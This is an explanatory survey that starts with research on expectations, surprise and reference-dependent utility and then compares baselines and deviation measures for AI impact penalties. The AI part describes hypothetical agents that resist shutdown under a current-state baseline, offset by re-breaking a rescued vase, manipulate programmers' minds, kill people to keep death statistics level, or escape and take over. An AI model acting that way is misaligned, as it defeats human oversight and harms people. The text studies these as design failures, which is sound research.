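Students whose grades beat their own predictions felt better and students whose grades fell short felt worse, while the grade itself had little detectable effect on positive feelings. In the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020), Villano says that the gap between predicted and actual grades affected students' emotions much more strongly than the grades did. The effect on positive feelings halved in about six hours and the effect on negative feelings in about eight.

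These students formed their own expectations, so those who overestimated their grades may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their moods. The gambling experiments don't have this weakness, because the researchers set the odds.

Relief from pain follows a similar pattern. In *Relief as a Reward*, researchers signalled to participants that they were safe from pain. Pessimistic participants, who were presumably more surprised, felt more relief than optimistic ones. Only the pessimists showed increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

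### Kőszegi and Rabin's model

Economists have built the comparison with expectations into a theory of what people want. In Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (2009), a person's utility in period $t$ has two parts:

$$u_t = m(c_t) + \sum_{\tau=t}^{T}\gamma_{t,\tau}\,N(F_{t,\tau}\mid F_{t-1,\tau})$$

The first part, $m(c_t)$, is consumption utility, which the person gets from what she has now, regardless of what she expected. The second is gain-loss utility. For the present period and each future period $\tau$, up to the last period $T$, the function $N$ compares her new beliefs about what she will consume, $F_{t,\tau}$, with her previous beliefs, $F_{t-1,\tau}$. The weights $\gamma_{t,\tau}$, which are unrelated to the forgetting factor in the happiness equation, can make news about the distant future count for less. In the simplest version, a gain of $x$ adds $\eta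 x$ and a loss of $x$ subtracts $\eta\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1, so bad news lowers utility more than equally good news raises it.

Suppose you might win £100, each pound is worth 1 to you, $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 2. The table compares the model with the change in expected value that Turner uses.

| Your chance of winning | Result | Change in expected value | Gain-loss utility | Total utility |
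| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | £100 | +50 | +50 | 150 |
| 0.5 | Nothing | −50 | −100 | −100 |
| 0.99 | £100 | +1 | +1 | 101 |
| 0.99 | Nothing | −99 | −198 | −198 |
| 1 | £100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With even odds, Turner's two changes average out to zero, but gain-loss utility averages −25, so uncertainty is unpleasant in itself. Now suppose you are sure of the £100, hear that your chance has fallen to a half, and then hear that this was a mistake. Turner's formula gives −50 and +50, which cancel. If news counts as much in advance as it does on the day, Kőszegi and Rabin's model gives −100 and +50, a net loss of 50 from the false alarm.

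People with such preferences would rather not receive information a little at a time. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 1997 experiment by Gneezy and Potters, in which people bet less on a lottery when they saw the result of every round than when they saw only the total for three rounds. The first group could also change their bets more often, but in a later experiment, most of the difference came from how often people saw results.

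Changes in belief can also matter when the average stays the same. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone with an even chance of spending either 0 or 100 minutes with the actor Johnny Depp. She then learns that it will be either 20 or 80. She expects 50 minutes on average both before and after the news, so Turner's formula gives zero. Kőszegi and Rabin instead compare the worse outcomes with each other (0 with 20) and the better outcomes with each other (100 with 80), which produces what they call "mixed feelings". With the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the 50% chance of gaining 20 minutes contributes +10, and the 50% chance of losing 20 contributes −20.

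The model also adds up gains and losses separately for different kinds of good. This helps with the case of the employee who would be equally happy in Leeds or Bristol and receives a letter assigning her to Leeds. If life in each city counts as a separate good, she gains one and loses the other, and the two don't cancel.

### Mugs, pens and counting zeros

Economists can test this model without asking anyone how they feel. If you hand out mugs and pens at random and then let people swap, most keep what they were given, which economists call the endowment effect. In Kőszegi and Rabin's explanation, someone who receives a mug expects to keep it, so she counts giving it up as a loss. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, she will swap only if she values the pen at more than one and a half times the mug. If she had expected from the start to be able to swap, she should be more willing to do so.

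Ericson and Fuster tested this in *Expectations as Endowments* (2010) by giving people an item and varying the probability that they would be allowed to trade it. People with a lower chance of being able to trade were more likely to want to keep the item. Ericson and Fuster concluded that expectations determine the reference point from which people count gains and losses.

Heffetz and List (2014), in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, got a different result. They used a coin flip to assign each person a mug or a pen, and told some of them they had a 99 per cent chance of having to keep it. Being assigned an item could affect a person's choice, but the expectation of keeping it did not play a large role. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported no evidence that expectations alone could reproduce any of the original effect.

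The evidence from experiments on effort is weaker. Abeler and colleagues (2011) paid people to count the zeros in tables of digits for as long as they liked. Each person had an even chance of receiving either what they had earned or a fixed sum. Someone who stops at €3 when the fixed sum is €7 risks getting €4 less than she might have had, so Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that people will work longer when the fixed sum is higher, and they did. But Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reports that Camerer and colleagues (2016) only weakly replicated this result with a much larger sample, and that Gneezy and colleagues (2017) found that it did not easily generalise.

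Heffetz suggests that an expectation has to sink in before people measure gains and losses against it. In an earlier example from Kőszegi and Rabin, someone who has long expected $100 learns that she won't get it. She believes the news at once, but five minutes later she still counts the missing money as a loss. Participants in laboratory experiments often have only five minutes to get used to a new probability.

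To speed this up, Heffetz had participants watch repeated demonstrations of the odds. Their choices moved towards Kőszegi and Rabin's prediction in two experiments with mugs and pens (480 people in total), but not in two experiments on counting (127 and 120 people). Heffetz suspects the counting task may be a poor test of the theory.

These failures count less against Turner than against Kőszegi and Rabin, because a person can be disappointed without changing what she chooses, and because the economic predictions also depend on how people form plans and which plans they think they will carry out. But Turner assumes that people compare events with their latest forecast. If Heffetz is right about the mugs, they don't always do this, and someone can know that an event is 99 per cent likely and still react as though she had not expected it.

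### When people are certain

The gambling and exam results support the claim that surprise makes feelings stronger, at least for small prizes and grades. They are much weaker evidence that a fully expected event has no felt impact. Players in the gambling game learned of each certain sum only when the choice appeared on the screen, so these sums were news to them too. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues gave the sums a weight of 0.14 per euro, almost as much as a pleasant surprise, but this doesn't show that fully expected events affect how people feel. A fairer test would be to tell people a week ahead that they will receive €10, then see whether they feel any better when the money arrives.

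The exam study comes closer, because the grade still affected negative feelings after the researchers controlled for the prediction error. If that estimate is right, a student who correctly predicted a bad grade felt somewhat worse than one who correctly predicted a good grade. Turner could reply that the student with the bad grade had already felt bad since leaving the exam, or had still hoped for a better grade. The effect was also small and might not appear in a larger study.

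His reply assumes that people who feel a loss early have less of it left to feel later. Research on "bracing" gives this some support. *On Averting Negative Emotion* describes how students lower their predictions as results approach, and discusses whether they really judge the result by the lowered prediction. The Miami researchers later asked 625 chemistry students what grade they expected, once after the exam and again just before they saw the result. Students tended to lower their expectations in that time, which softened their first reaction to a disappointing grade, but the benefit didn't last.

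Kalokerinos (2022), in *Ready for the Worst*, followed students awaiting grades and people awaiting a stressful laboratory task, and found that feeling bad beforehand did not protect them emotionally when the grade or task came. This is not decisive either, because people can feel anxious without expecting a bad outcome, as when a student dreads the result of an exam she is almost sure she has passed.

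Kőszegi and Rabin's model suggests a more plausible account of events that people fully expect. In the last row of the table, the person who knew she would win gets nothing from the news but still gets 100 from the money. A toothache she foresaw would bring no loss from the news but would still lower her consumption utility. Turner can keep his formula by using "impact" only for the reaction to news, but then no measurement of a family's grief after an expected death could be evidence against the theory.

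## Comparing with the starting state or with a world where the agent never acted

An agent that loses reward for departing from people's expectations can avoid the loss by changing what they expect. Two simpler baselines that don't depend on expectations are the world as it was when the agent started and the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described both in 2016 and called the first "very naive", but the argument for it is better than that suggests.

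### The world as the agent found it

The starting-state baseline is always $s_0$, the state in which the agent began, so the penalty at step $t$ is

$$\lambda \cdot d(s_t;\,s_0)$$

The starting state is the easiest baseline to compute because the designer only needs a record of one state and doesn't have to predict what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues say that it works well where the agent is the only source of change. In that case, the agent caused any difference from $s_0$.

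The best argument for comparing with the starting state is the assumption behind impact penalties in general, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

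Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that makes this inference. It considers many possible descriptions $\theta$ of what Alice values, and works out how probable each one makes the state that the robot found:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history}\mid\theta)$$

It then picks the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most probable, assuming that Alice usually does what best serves her values.

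Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half of the equally short routes go over the vase. If she didn't care about vases, the chance of this one surviving was $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. If she cared and always walked round it, it was sure to survive. An intact vase is therefore about 1,000 times more likely if she cares. The robot can't learn anything from the carpet, which looks the same whether she walked on it or not. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice, as if the human had picked it from all the states the robot might have found.

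But the same inference can give the robot a reason to change things. In one of Shah and colleagues' test worlds, a toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries. When the robot arrived, one was left and the train was running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so the robot delivered the remaining battery, even though its stated task was only to reach a door. A penalty for departing from $s_0$ treats that delivery as a side effect. People's having arranged the world is therefore a better reason to learn from its starting state than to preserve that state.

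The plain comparison has some advantages over the algorithm. When the algorithm was given Alice's starting position, it let the robot break a vase far from any route she would have taken, because the vase's survival was no evidence that she cared about it. Shah and colleagues also point out that the algorithm wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. A penalty for departing from $s_0$ would protect both the vase and the oxygen. The penalty also needs no model of Alice, whereas the algorithm needed a model of how its world worked and relied on features that the researchers had chosen by hand.

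The state of a place also reflects what people were unable to do. A roof may leak because the owner can't afford a new one, and a robot would then be wrong to take the leak as a sign of what the owner wants. Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in a world where Alice had collected two apples. If the algorithm assumed that she had been at work for 100 steps when she had had much less time, it underestimated how much she wanted apples.

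### Interference

Most environments change whether or not an agent acts. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) observes that the starting-state baseline can penalise an agent because the hands of a clock have moved. The agent can reduce its penalty by stopping the clock. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that such an agent would resist every other source of change, including the actions of other agents.

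Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. With no penalty, it leaves the dish alone. With a starting-state penalty, it has a reason to knock the dish off, just as the robot on the bus had a reason to take a sandwich.

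In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, an agent with a penalty for departing from $s_0$ immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it in place. The description of the world included one feature for each track position and one for whether the train was broken. A train that has moved on differs from $s_0$ in two features, the position it left and the one it now occupies. Breaking the train at its original position changes only one feature, so it counts as the smaller change.

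The agent would have had no reason to stop the train if the features had included "running" instead of the train's position. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the similar example of a spinning fan, whose state changes constantly if we record the position of its blades but stays the same if we record only that it is on. But a designer would have to foresee every routine change, and choosing different features can't remove some of them. For example, a restaurant needs its customers to eat, which turns uneaten meals into eaten ones.

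The problem also grows with time. If a household robot starts work when a child is five, by her fifteenth birthday ten years of growing up count as deviation from the starting-state baseline.

### Comparing with the current state

A variant of this baseline uses the state just before each action, so the baseline for $s_t$ is $s_{t-1}$. The child's growth then counts as a tiny change each day instead of an ever larger departure from the age of five. The sushi still counts as a change when the person eats it, but only once.

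A reader of Vika's post on baselines suggested using the current state as the baseline for a self-driving car that will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. A baseline in which the car does nothing includes the pedestrian's death. In the current state the pedestrian is alive, so the death is a much bigger change from that state than braking is.

Alex Turner replied that he liked the idea a lot and often came back to it. But as far as he could tell, it would give agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. This puzzled the reader, because an agent that lets people switch it off seems to have as little impact as it can. Turner explained that the agent is on now and able to stay on, so letting itself be shut down would count as a large change.

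A numerical example illustrates his objection. Turner's own deviation measure is the change in how well the agent could pursue various goals. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off, and consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent's expected return for this goal is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ if it stays on forever and 0 once it is off.

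| The agent's choice | What it can expect afterwards | Change from the current state (100) | Change from doing nothing (0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lets the person press the switch | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Disables the switch | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With the current state as the baseline, the agent receives the full penalty for obeying and none for disabling the switch. Using inaction as the baseline reverses these penalties. The starting state has the same defect as the current state, because the agent was also on at the start.

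Shutdown adds to the penalty partly because of the choice of deviation measure $d$. If $d$ counted only broken vases and injured pedestrians, shutdown would add nothing. But relative reachability and attainable utility, two of the main measures researchers use, both depend on what the agent can still do, which is nothing once it is shut down.

### The world without the agent's actions

The initial inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Naiff and Goel write it as

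$$b_t = T_{\varnothing}^{\,t}(s_0)$$

where $T_{\varnothing}$ moves the world forward by one step in which the agent does nothing, and the superscript $t$ means that this happens $t$ times. If chance plays a part, the baseline is a set of possible states, each with its own probability.

This baseline removes the agent's reason to take the sushi. If the agent leaves the dish alone, the person eats it in both worlds, so the meal doesn't count as impact, but taking the dish does. The agent also incurs no penalty for changes that would happen without it, such as clocks running and children growing up.

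Shah and colleagues think their argument about Alice also explains this baseline's appeal, since an agent is more likely to spoil a well-arranged world by acting than by doing nothing. Turner and colleagues distinguish two versions of the assumption that the world is already well arranged. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have put things where they want them, while the initial inaction baseline assumes that they have set up processes that will keep serving them, such as a conveyor belt that brings lunch.

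That assumption can fail from the first moment. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the agent then does nothing, the car probably crashes, so the baseline includes a crash and safe driving counts as a deviation from it. The result is different if the baseline is a world where nobody installed the agent, because the human would still be driving. The paper notes that these two definitions of inaction are not quite the same, since even an idle agent can affect its surroundings.

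### Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose the second definition. They were concerned with AI systems powerful enough to make a simple goal dangerous. A system that wants to keep spam out of one email account, for example, could succeed by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving the AI the goal

$$U = u - \mu R$$

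This is the usual penalty formula, with $u$ for performance on the task, $R$ for impact and $\mu$ in place of $\lambda$. $u$ is designed to have an upper limit that the AI can get close to fairly easily. Suppose $u$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\mu$ is 1,000. The AI can then never gain by having an impact above 0.001, because the penalty would exceed the maximum value of $u$. Without the limit, an AI that makes paperclips could outweigh any impact penalty by making enough of them.

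Armstrong and Levinstein define the baseline by making it slightly uncertain whether the AI will turn on. The activation signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The AI should act so that the world given $X$ is much like the world given $\neg X$. Failure can be extremely rare, but its probability must be above zero, because otherwise the probabilities given $\neg X$ would be undefined.

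This is close to a counterfactual but not identical, because the AI estimates what the world would be like given that the signal failed, and the failure itself would affect what people do. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that people would start to doubt their estimate of the odds and would probably try again. If they did, the comparison world would soon contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity and say that a true counterfactual may be preferable.

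They also suggest putting the AI in a sealed box, to hide whether it is on rather than to contain it. People outside then can't react to the mere fact that the AI is running, so any visible difference between the two worlds comes from its decisions.

Even then, the worlds will differ in the positions of countless atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world $w$ by a long list of coarse variables, $V_w$, and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers. They call the approach "twenty billion questions" because a very powerful AI should find it hard to seize control without disturbing some of so many variables. The AI estimates the effects itself, so nobody has to measure them. The list leaves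 out anything tied too directly to the AI being on, such as its own electricity use, but could include the whole county's.

One possible measure of impact is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values:

$$R = \max_{w}\,\big|P(V_w\mid X) - P(V_w\mid \neg X)\big|$$

Suppose there are only two variables, whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down and whether the pressure in Dhaka is high or low. If these are independent and evenly balanced, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25 without the AI. An AI that rigs the exchange to close up every day raises the probability of two combinations to 0.5 and lowers that of the other two to 0, so $R$ is 0.25. An AI that controls both variables can make one combination certain, which makes $R$ 0.75.

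This version of $R$ detects changes less well as the list of variables gets longer. Thirty such variables have about a billion combinations, each with a probability of about one in a billion. Rigging the exchange doubles the probability of half of them, so $R$ is only about one in a billion. Even if the AI fixed twenty of the thirty variables, $R$ would be only about 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as an example and say that softer versions could work. Measuring each variable separately avoids the problem, because the chance of the exchange closing up rises from 0.5 to 1 however many other variables there are. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Stuart Armstrong, 2017) describes such a measure, a weighted sum of the deviations in all the variables.

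He also explains why the list should include remote things. Most people would happily accept a cure for cancer that made Venus one degree warmer. But the weight on Venus has little to do with how much people care about it. Only an immensely powerful AI could warm Venus, so a change there would show that the attempt to limit its impact had failed completely.

But purely physical weights would be dangerous. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is the amount of mass out of place, killing everyone on Earth would add almost nothing to it. They conclude that a designer has to list which changes matter to people, though impact penalties were supposed to make that kind of list unnecessary.

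### Effects that nobody could foresee

Armstrong and Levinstein, like Naiff and Goel, want to count only the effects that an AI can predict. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for the candidate who wins. Since the AI couldn't have predicted the effect of the apricots, each candidate's chances were about the same with the AI on as with it off, and $R$ stays low.

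GreaterWrong's *low impact*, an article on AI systems that try to avoid large side effects, raises the worry that this aim might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Including a variable for the total number of deaths would address that case, because the AI could predict the total without knowing who would die.

More seriously, the excuse disappears as the AI gets better at prediction. An AI that could predict how apricots affect this voter would have to count the election as part of its impact, and it would have to count similar side effects for most of its other actions. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to do nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty enough to let it act, to cause harm that the penalty can't distinguish from harmless disturbance. They don't think coarse variables solve this, because the weather is chaotic and its effects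 are visible even in a coarse description.

### Allowing one large effect

The AI can match this baseline by doing nothing, so its designers need a way to get useful work out of it. They could start with a very large $\mu$ and reduce it until the AI does something. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe because the AI might do nothing through a million reductions and become dangerous at the next one. There may be no safe setting, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

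"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" favors exempting the effect that people want. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI won't aim the laser, because saving the Earth makes an enormous difference. The paper therefore uses two AIs, one to calculate the horizontal coordinate and one to calculate the vertical.

The horizontal AI cares only about worlds in which the vertical AI is off. In those worlds the laser has no correct vertical coordinate and misses, so giving the right horizontal coordinate changes very little. The horizontal AI therefore gives the right coordinate, even if it is almost certain that the vertical AI is on. The vertical AI reasons the same way about the horizontal one, so both coordinates are correct and the laser hits the asteroid.

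The penalty still covers much of what people would want to prevent. If the horizontal AI escaped and took over the world, the impact would be large whether or not the vertical AI was on. But neither AI is penalized for harm that occurs only when both are on, because the exemption that allows them to deflect the asteroid also covers everything else that depends on both. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar gap when they consider extending the idea to AIs that act in the world. A rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on would count as low impact. The method also fails if the two AIs can observe each other, since each would have to assume that the other was off while watching it work.

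### Rescuing a vase and then breaking it

In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the initial inaction baseline has a fault that the starting state baseline doesn't. A vase is on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and its designer wants it to do that and then stop.

Suppose the task lasts 20 steps. The agent can take the vase off at step 2 for a reward of 1, and if it does nothing, the vase breaks at step 5. The penalty is 0.1 for each step on which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. Other differences carry no penalty.

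| What the agent does | Reward | Steps with a penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it alone | 1 | 16 (steps 5 to 20) | −0.6 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back, and it breaks at step 8 | 1 | 3 (steps 5 to 7) | 0.7 |

The vase is broken in the baseline from step 5 onwards, so a whole vase counts as a deviation. The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then sending the vase back to be destroyed, which is called offsetting. Even with a smaller penalty of 0.01 per step, putting the vase back yields 0.97, while leaving it alone after the rescue yields 0.84. With $s_0$ as the baseline, the agent would have no such reason to destroy the vase, because it was whole at the start.

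Lindner and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the reward and the reason for the task. The designer wanted the vase to survive but rewarded the agent only for moving it. Most tasks have too many consequences to reward one by one, so the agent gets no reward for the ones the designer leaves out but is still penalized for them.

In a more alarming version on GreaterWrong, an AI cures cancer and then causes enough other deaths to keep the world's death statistics where they would otherwise have been. The total number of deaths was a useful variable in the poison example, but here it gives the AI a reason to kill.

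GreaterWrong describes another example of interference, in which an AI alters its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had remained idle. The initial inaction baseline gives an agent no reason to stop changes that would have happened without it. But once the agent has acted, other people respond in ways that depart from the baseline, and the agent can reduce those departures by controlling the people.

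Offsetting can do more damage the longer an agent waits. Naiff and Goel point out that people make decisions that depend on earlier changes, so reversing an old change may cause severe harm. A robot that built a bridge ten years ago can reduce its penalty by demolishing it, because the baseline still has no bridge, even if a town has since grown up on the far bank. Some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. But Turner and colleagues proposed removing all incentive to offset by restarting the comparison at every step.

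## Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment

The initial inaction baseline drifts away from the real world as an agent works, because it leaves out everything the agent has done and everyone's responses to it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced a baseline that starts again from the real world at every step. This stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action:

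$$b_t = T_{\varnothing}(s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the state just before that action, and $T_{\varnothing}$ is again one step of inaction. Everything the agent did earlier is already part of $s_{t-1}$, so it appears in both worlds and cancels out. Changes that happen without the agent during the step, such as a conveyor belt moving, cancel out too, so the agent has no reason to stop them.

### Why researchers preferred it

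With this baseline, an agent can always avoid a penalty by doing nothing. With the initial inaction baseline, an agent that has already acted may incur a penalty even if it does nothing now. The robot that built a bridge ten years ago, for example, still incurs a penalty for it today.

Turner and colleagues also wanted to penalize the agent only once for each action. Krakovna and colleagues, who adopted a variant of the baseline, add that the agent then receives the penalty at the same time as the reward. The robot weighs the two when it decides whether to build the bridge, and demolishing the bridge later doesn't cancel the penalty.

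The stepwise baseline also accounts for how other people have responded to the agent's earlier actions. Suppose a household robot has cooked dinner every night for a month, and the family has stopped buying ready meals. If the robot had never acted, the freezer would still be full of them, so the initial inaction baseline gives the robot a reason to restock it. The stepwise baseline starts from the freezer as the family now keeps it, so it gives no such reason. Turner and colleagues describe the underlying assumption as one about how the world comes to suit people as they keep adjusting their arrangements to what the agent does.

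Naiff and Goel discuss a similar comparison, the "future inaction baseline", in which the agent stops acting from now on. They say it requires only causal reasoning, not counterfactual reasoning. Before the agent acts, it only has to predict the results of two options that are still open to it. With the initial inaction baseline, the bridge-building robot would have to work out how ten years would have gone without it. Once the agent has acted, however, the world in which it did nothing is a counterfactual under the future inaction baseline too.

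*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, for two of the same reasons: doing nothing incurs no penalty, and the agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action. Krakovna told AXRP that she once thought the stepwise baseline clearly better than the initial one, but that she no longer considers it a good choice because of her doubts about delayed effects.

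### A vase dropped from a high-rise

Suppose an agent on the balcony of a high-rise lets go of a vase, which hits the ground two steps later.

| Step | What happens | What would happen if the agent did nothing at that step | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent lets go, and the vase is whole and in the air | The vase is whole and in the agent's hand | Position only |
| 2 | The vase is whole and falling | The vase is whole and falling | None |
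| 3 | The vase breaks | The vase breaks | None |

At step 1 the vase isn't broken yet, and by step 3 it would break whatever the agent did, so comparing only the two states never detects the breakage.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what will happen from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. The agent's model runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. At step 1, the vase breaks in the first rollout but stays in the agent's hand in the second, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

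Rollouts also remove the agent's reason to put a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it. Take the earlier example, in which the rescue earned a reward of 1, with the smaller penalty of 0.01 per step, and let the rollouts run to the end of the task at step 20. The rescue keeps the vase whole for 16 steps on which it would have been broken, so the agent immediately gets a penalty of 0.16. If it then puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 8, the vase is broken for 13 steps on which it would have been whole, which adds a penalty of 0.13. The agent's total is therefore 0.84 if it leaves the rescued vase alone and 0.71 if it puts it back. With the initial inaction baseline, leaving the vase alone also gave 0.84, but putting it back gave 0.97.

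Researchers have compared rollouts in different ways. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single future step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step and give later steps less weight. Their "rollout value" of a state $s_t$ is

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,V(s_{t+k})$$

where $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction and $V$ is a measure of how good a state is. For simplicity, let $V$ be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. A vase that stays whole has a rollout value of 1. One that breaks after two steps has a value of 0.19, so dropping it costs 0.81. If the vase takes 20 steps to break, the cost is only 0.12, but it never falls to zero.

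Naiff and Goel observe that a comparison over a fixed-length window behaves like a short initial inaction baseline. The agent can still offset its actions inside the window, and it ignores harm that occurs after the window ends. They think such a window may be a useful middle ground, because people want an agent to undo some of its temporary effects.

Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its action. An agent considering a jump, for example, can't plan its landing, because the rollout includes no further actions. A surgical robot would have the same problem with its first incision, because the rollout leaves the wound open.

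They suggest predicting what the agent will really do next instead of assuming that it does nothing. The surgical robot's rollout would then include the stitches. But once the robot has made the incision, doing nothing incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, so its reason to close the wound would have to come from its task reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which Krakovna co-wrote, makes the same general complaint about the delayed effects of actions that a task requires, such as a robot opening the front door to go to the shop.

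### Relative reachability in full

Once designers have chosen a baseline, they still need a deviation measure. The relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues starts from how easily the agent can get from one state $x$ to another state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the target state if it follows policy $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. The formula uses the policy that gets there best. The discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If it is 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance makes no difference, and $R$ is the probability of ever getting there.

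The discount factor $\gamma_r$ determines whether an agent is penalized for reversible damage. On AXRP, the interviewer asked about an agent that breaks a vase it could mend. With $\gamma_r = 1$, states with a whole vase are still fully reachable, so the agent receives no penalty. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and a repair that takes 20 steps, the reachability of the mended vase is about 0.82 instead of 1, so the agent is penalized.

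Relative reachability then averages the losses over all states, counting the loss as zero for any state that is easier to reach than from the baseline.

One of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds contains a box that blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. In a simplified version that ignores the agent's own position, the box starts at B and could also be at A, at C or in the corner. Moving it from B to any of the others takes five steps, and moving it between any two of the others takes ten, except that nothing gets it out of the corner. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachabilities are:

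| Where the box might go | Agent does nothing (box at B) | Agent pushes it to C | Agent pushes it into the corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Average loss | 0 | 0.04 | 0.73 |

Both pushes change the world, but the penalty for the push into the corner is about twenty times as large because it closes off so many later options. A measure based only on getting back to the starting state doesn't distinguish between the two pushes in the original test world. The agent ends up on the far side whichever way it pushes the box there, so it can't restore the starting state exactly.

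Krakovna and colleagues replace each reachability with its rollout value when they use the stepwise baseline. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt then counts as a loss, even though the agent could still take the vase off.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states needs a million figures. Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which instead tracks the agent's ability to pursue a limited set of auxiliary goals. The agent never has to achieve these goals, which serve to measure impact. An action has a large impact if it greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many of them.

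The reading on each gauge is a number $Q_i(s,a)$. It is the total reward that the agent could expect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did whatever served goal $i$ best, with later rewards counting for less. The AUP penalty adds up how far each reading differs from the reading for the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

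This sum is then divided by a scale, which is the total of all the readings for the no-op, and multiplied by $\lambda$:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{scale}}$$

Dividing by the scale matters because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary. Multiplying all their rewards by ten would not change the best way to pursue them, but without the division it would make the penalty ten times larger. The scale also becomes ten times larger, so dividing by it cancels the increase. This version of the scale requires the auxiliary rewards to be positive. Designers can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later used a simpler version that averages the changes and omits the scale.

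The designers don't need to know the correct goal to choose the auxiliary ones. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who give a factory robot a flawed reward, notice the robot's mistakes and then correct the reward. The correction is useless if the robot has already wrecked the equipment, so the robot should stay able to pursue the correct goal even before it is told what that goal is. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and the correct goal may well be one of them. The method relies on goals sharing requirements like this, so that protecting the robot's ability to pursue some goals tends to protect its ability to pursue others. In the paper's small test worlds, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough for the method to work.

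### A choice between two routes

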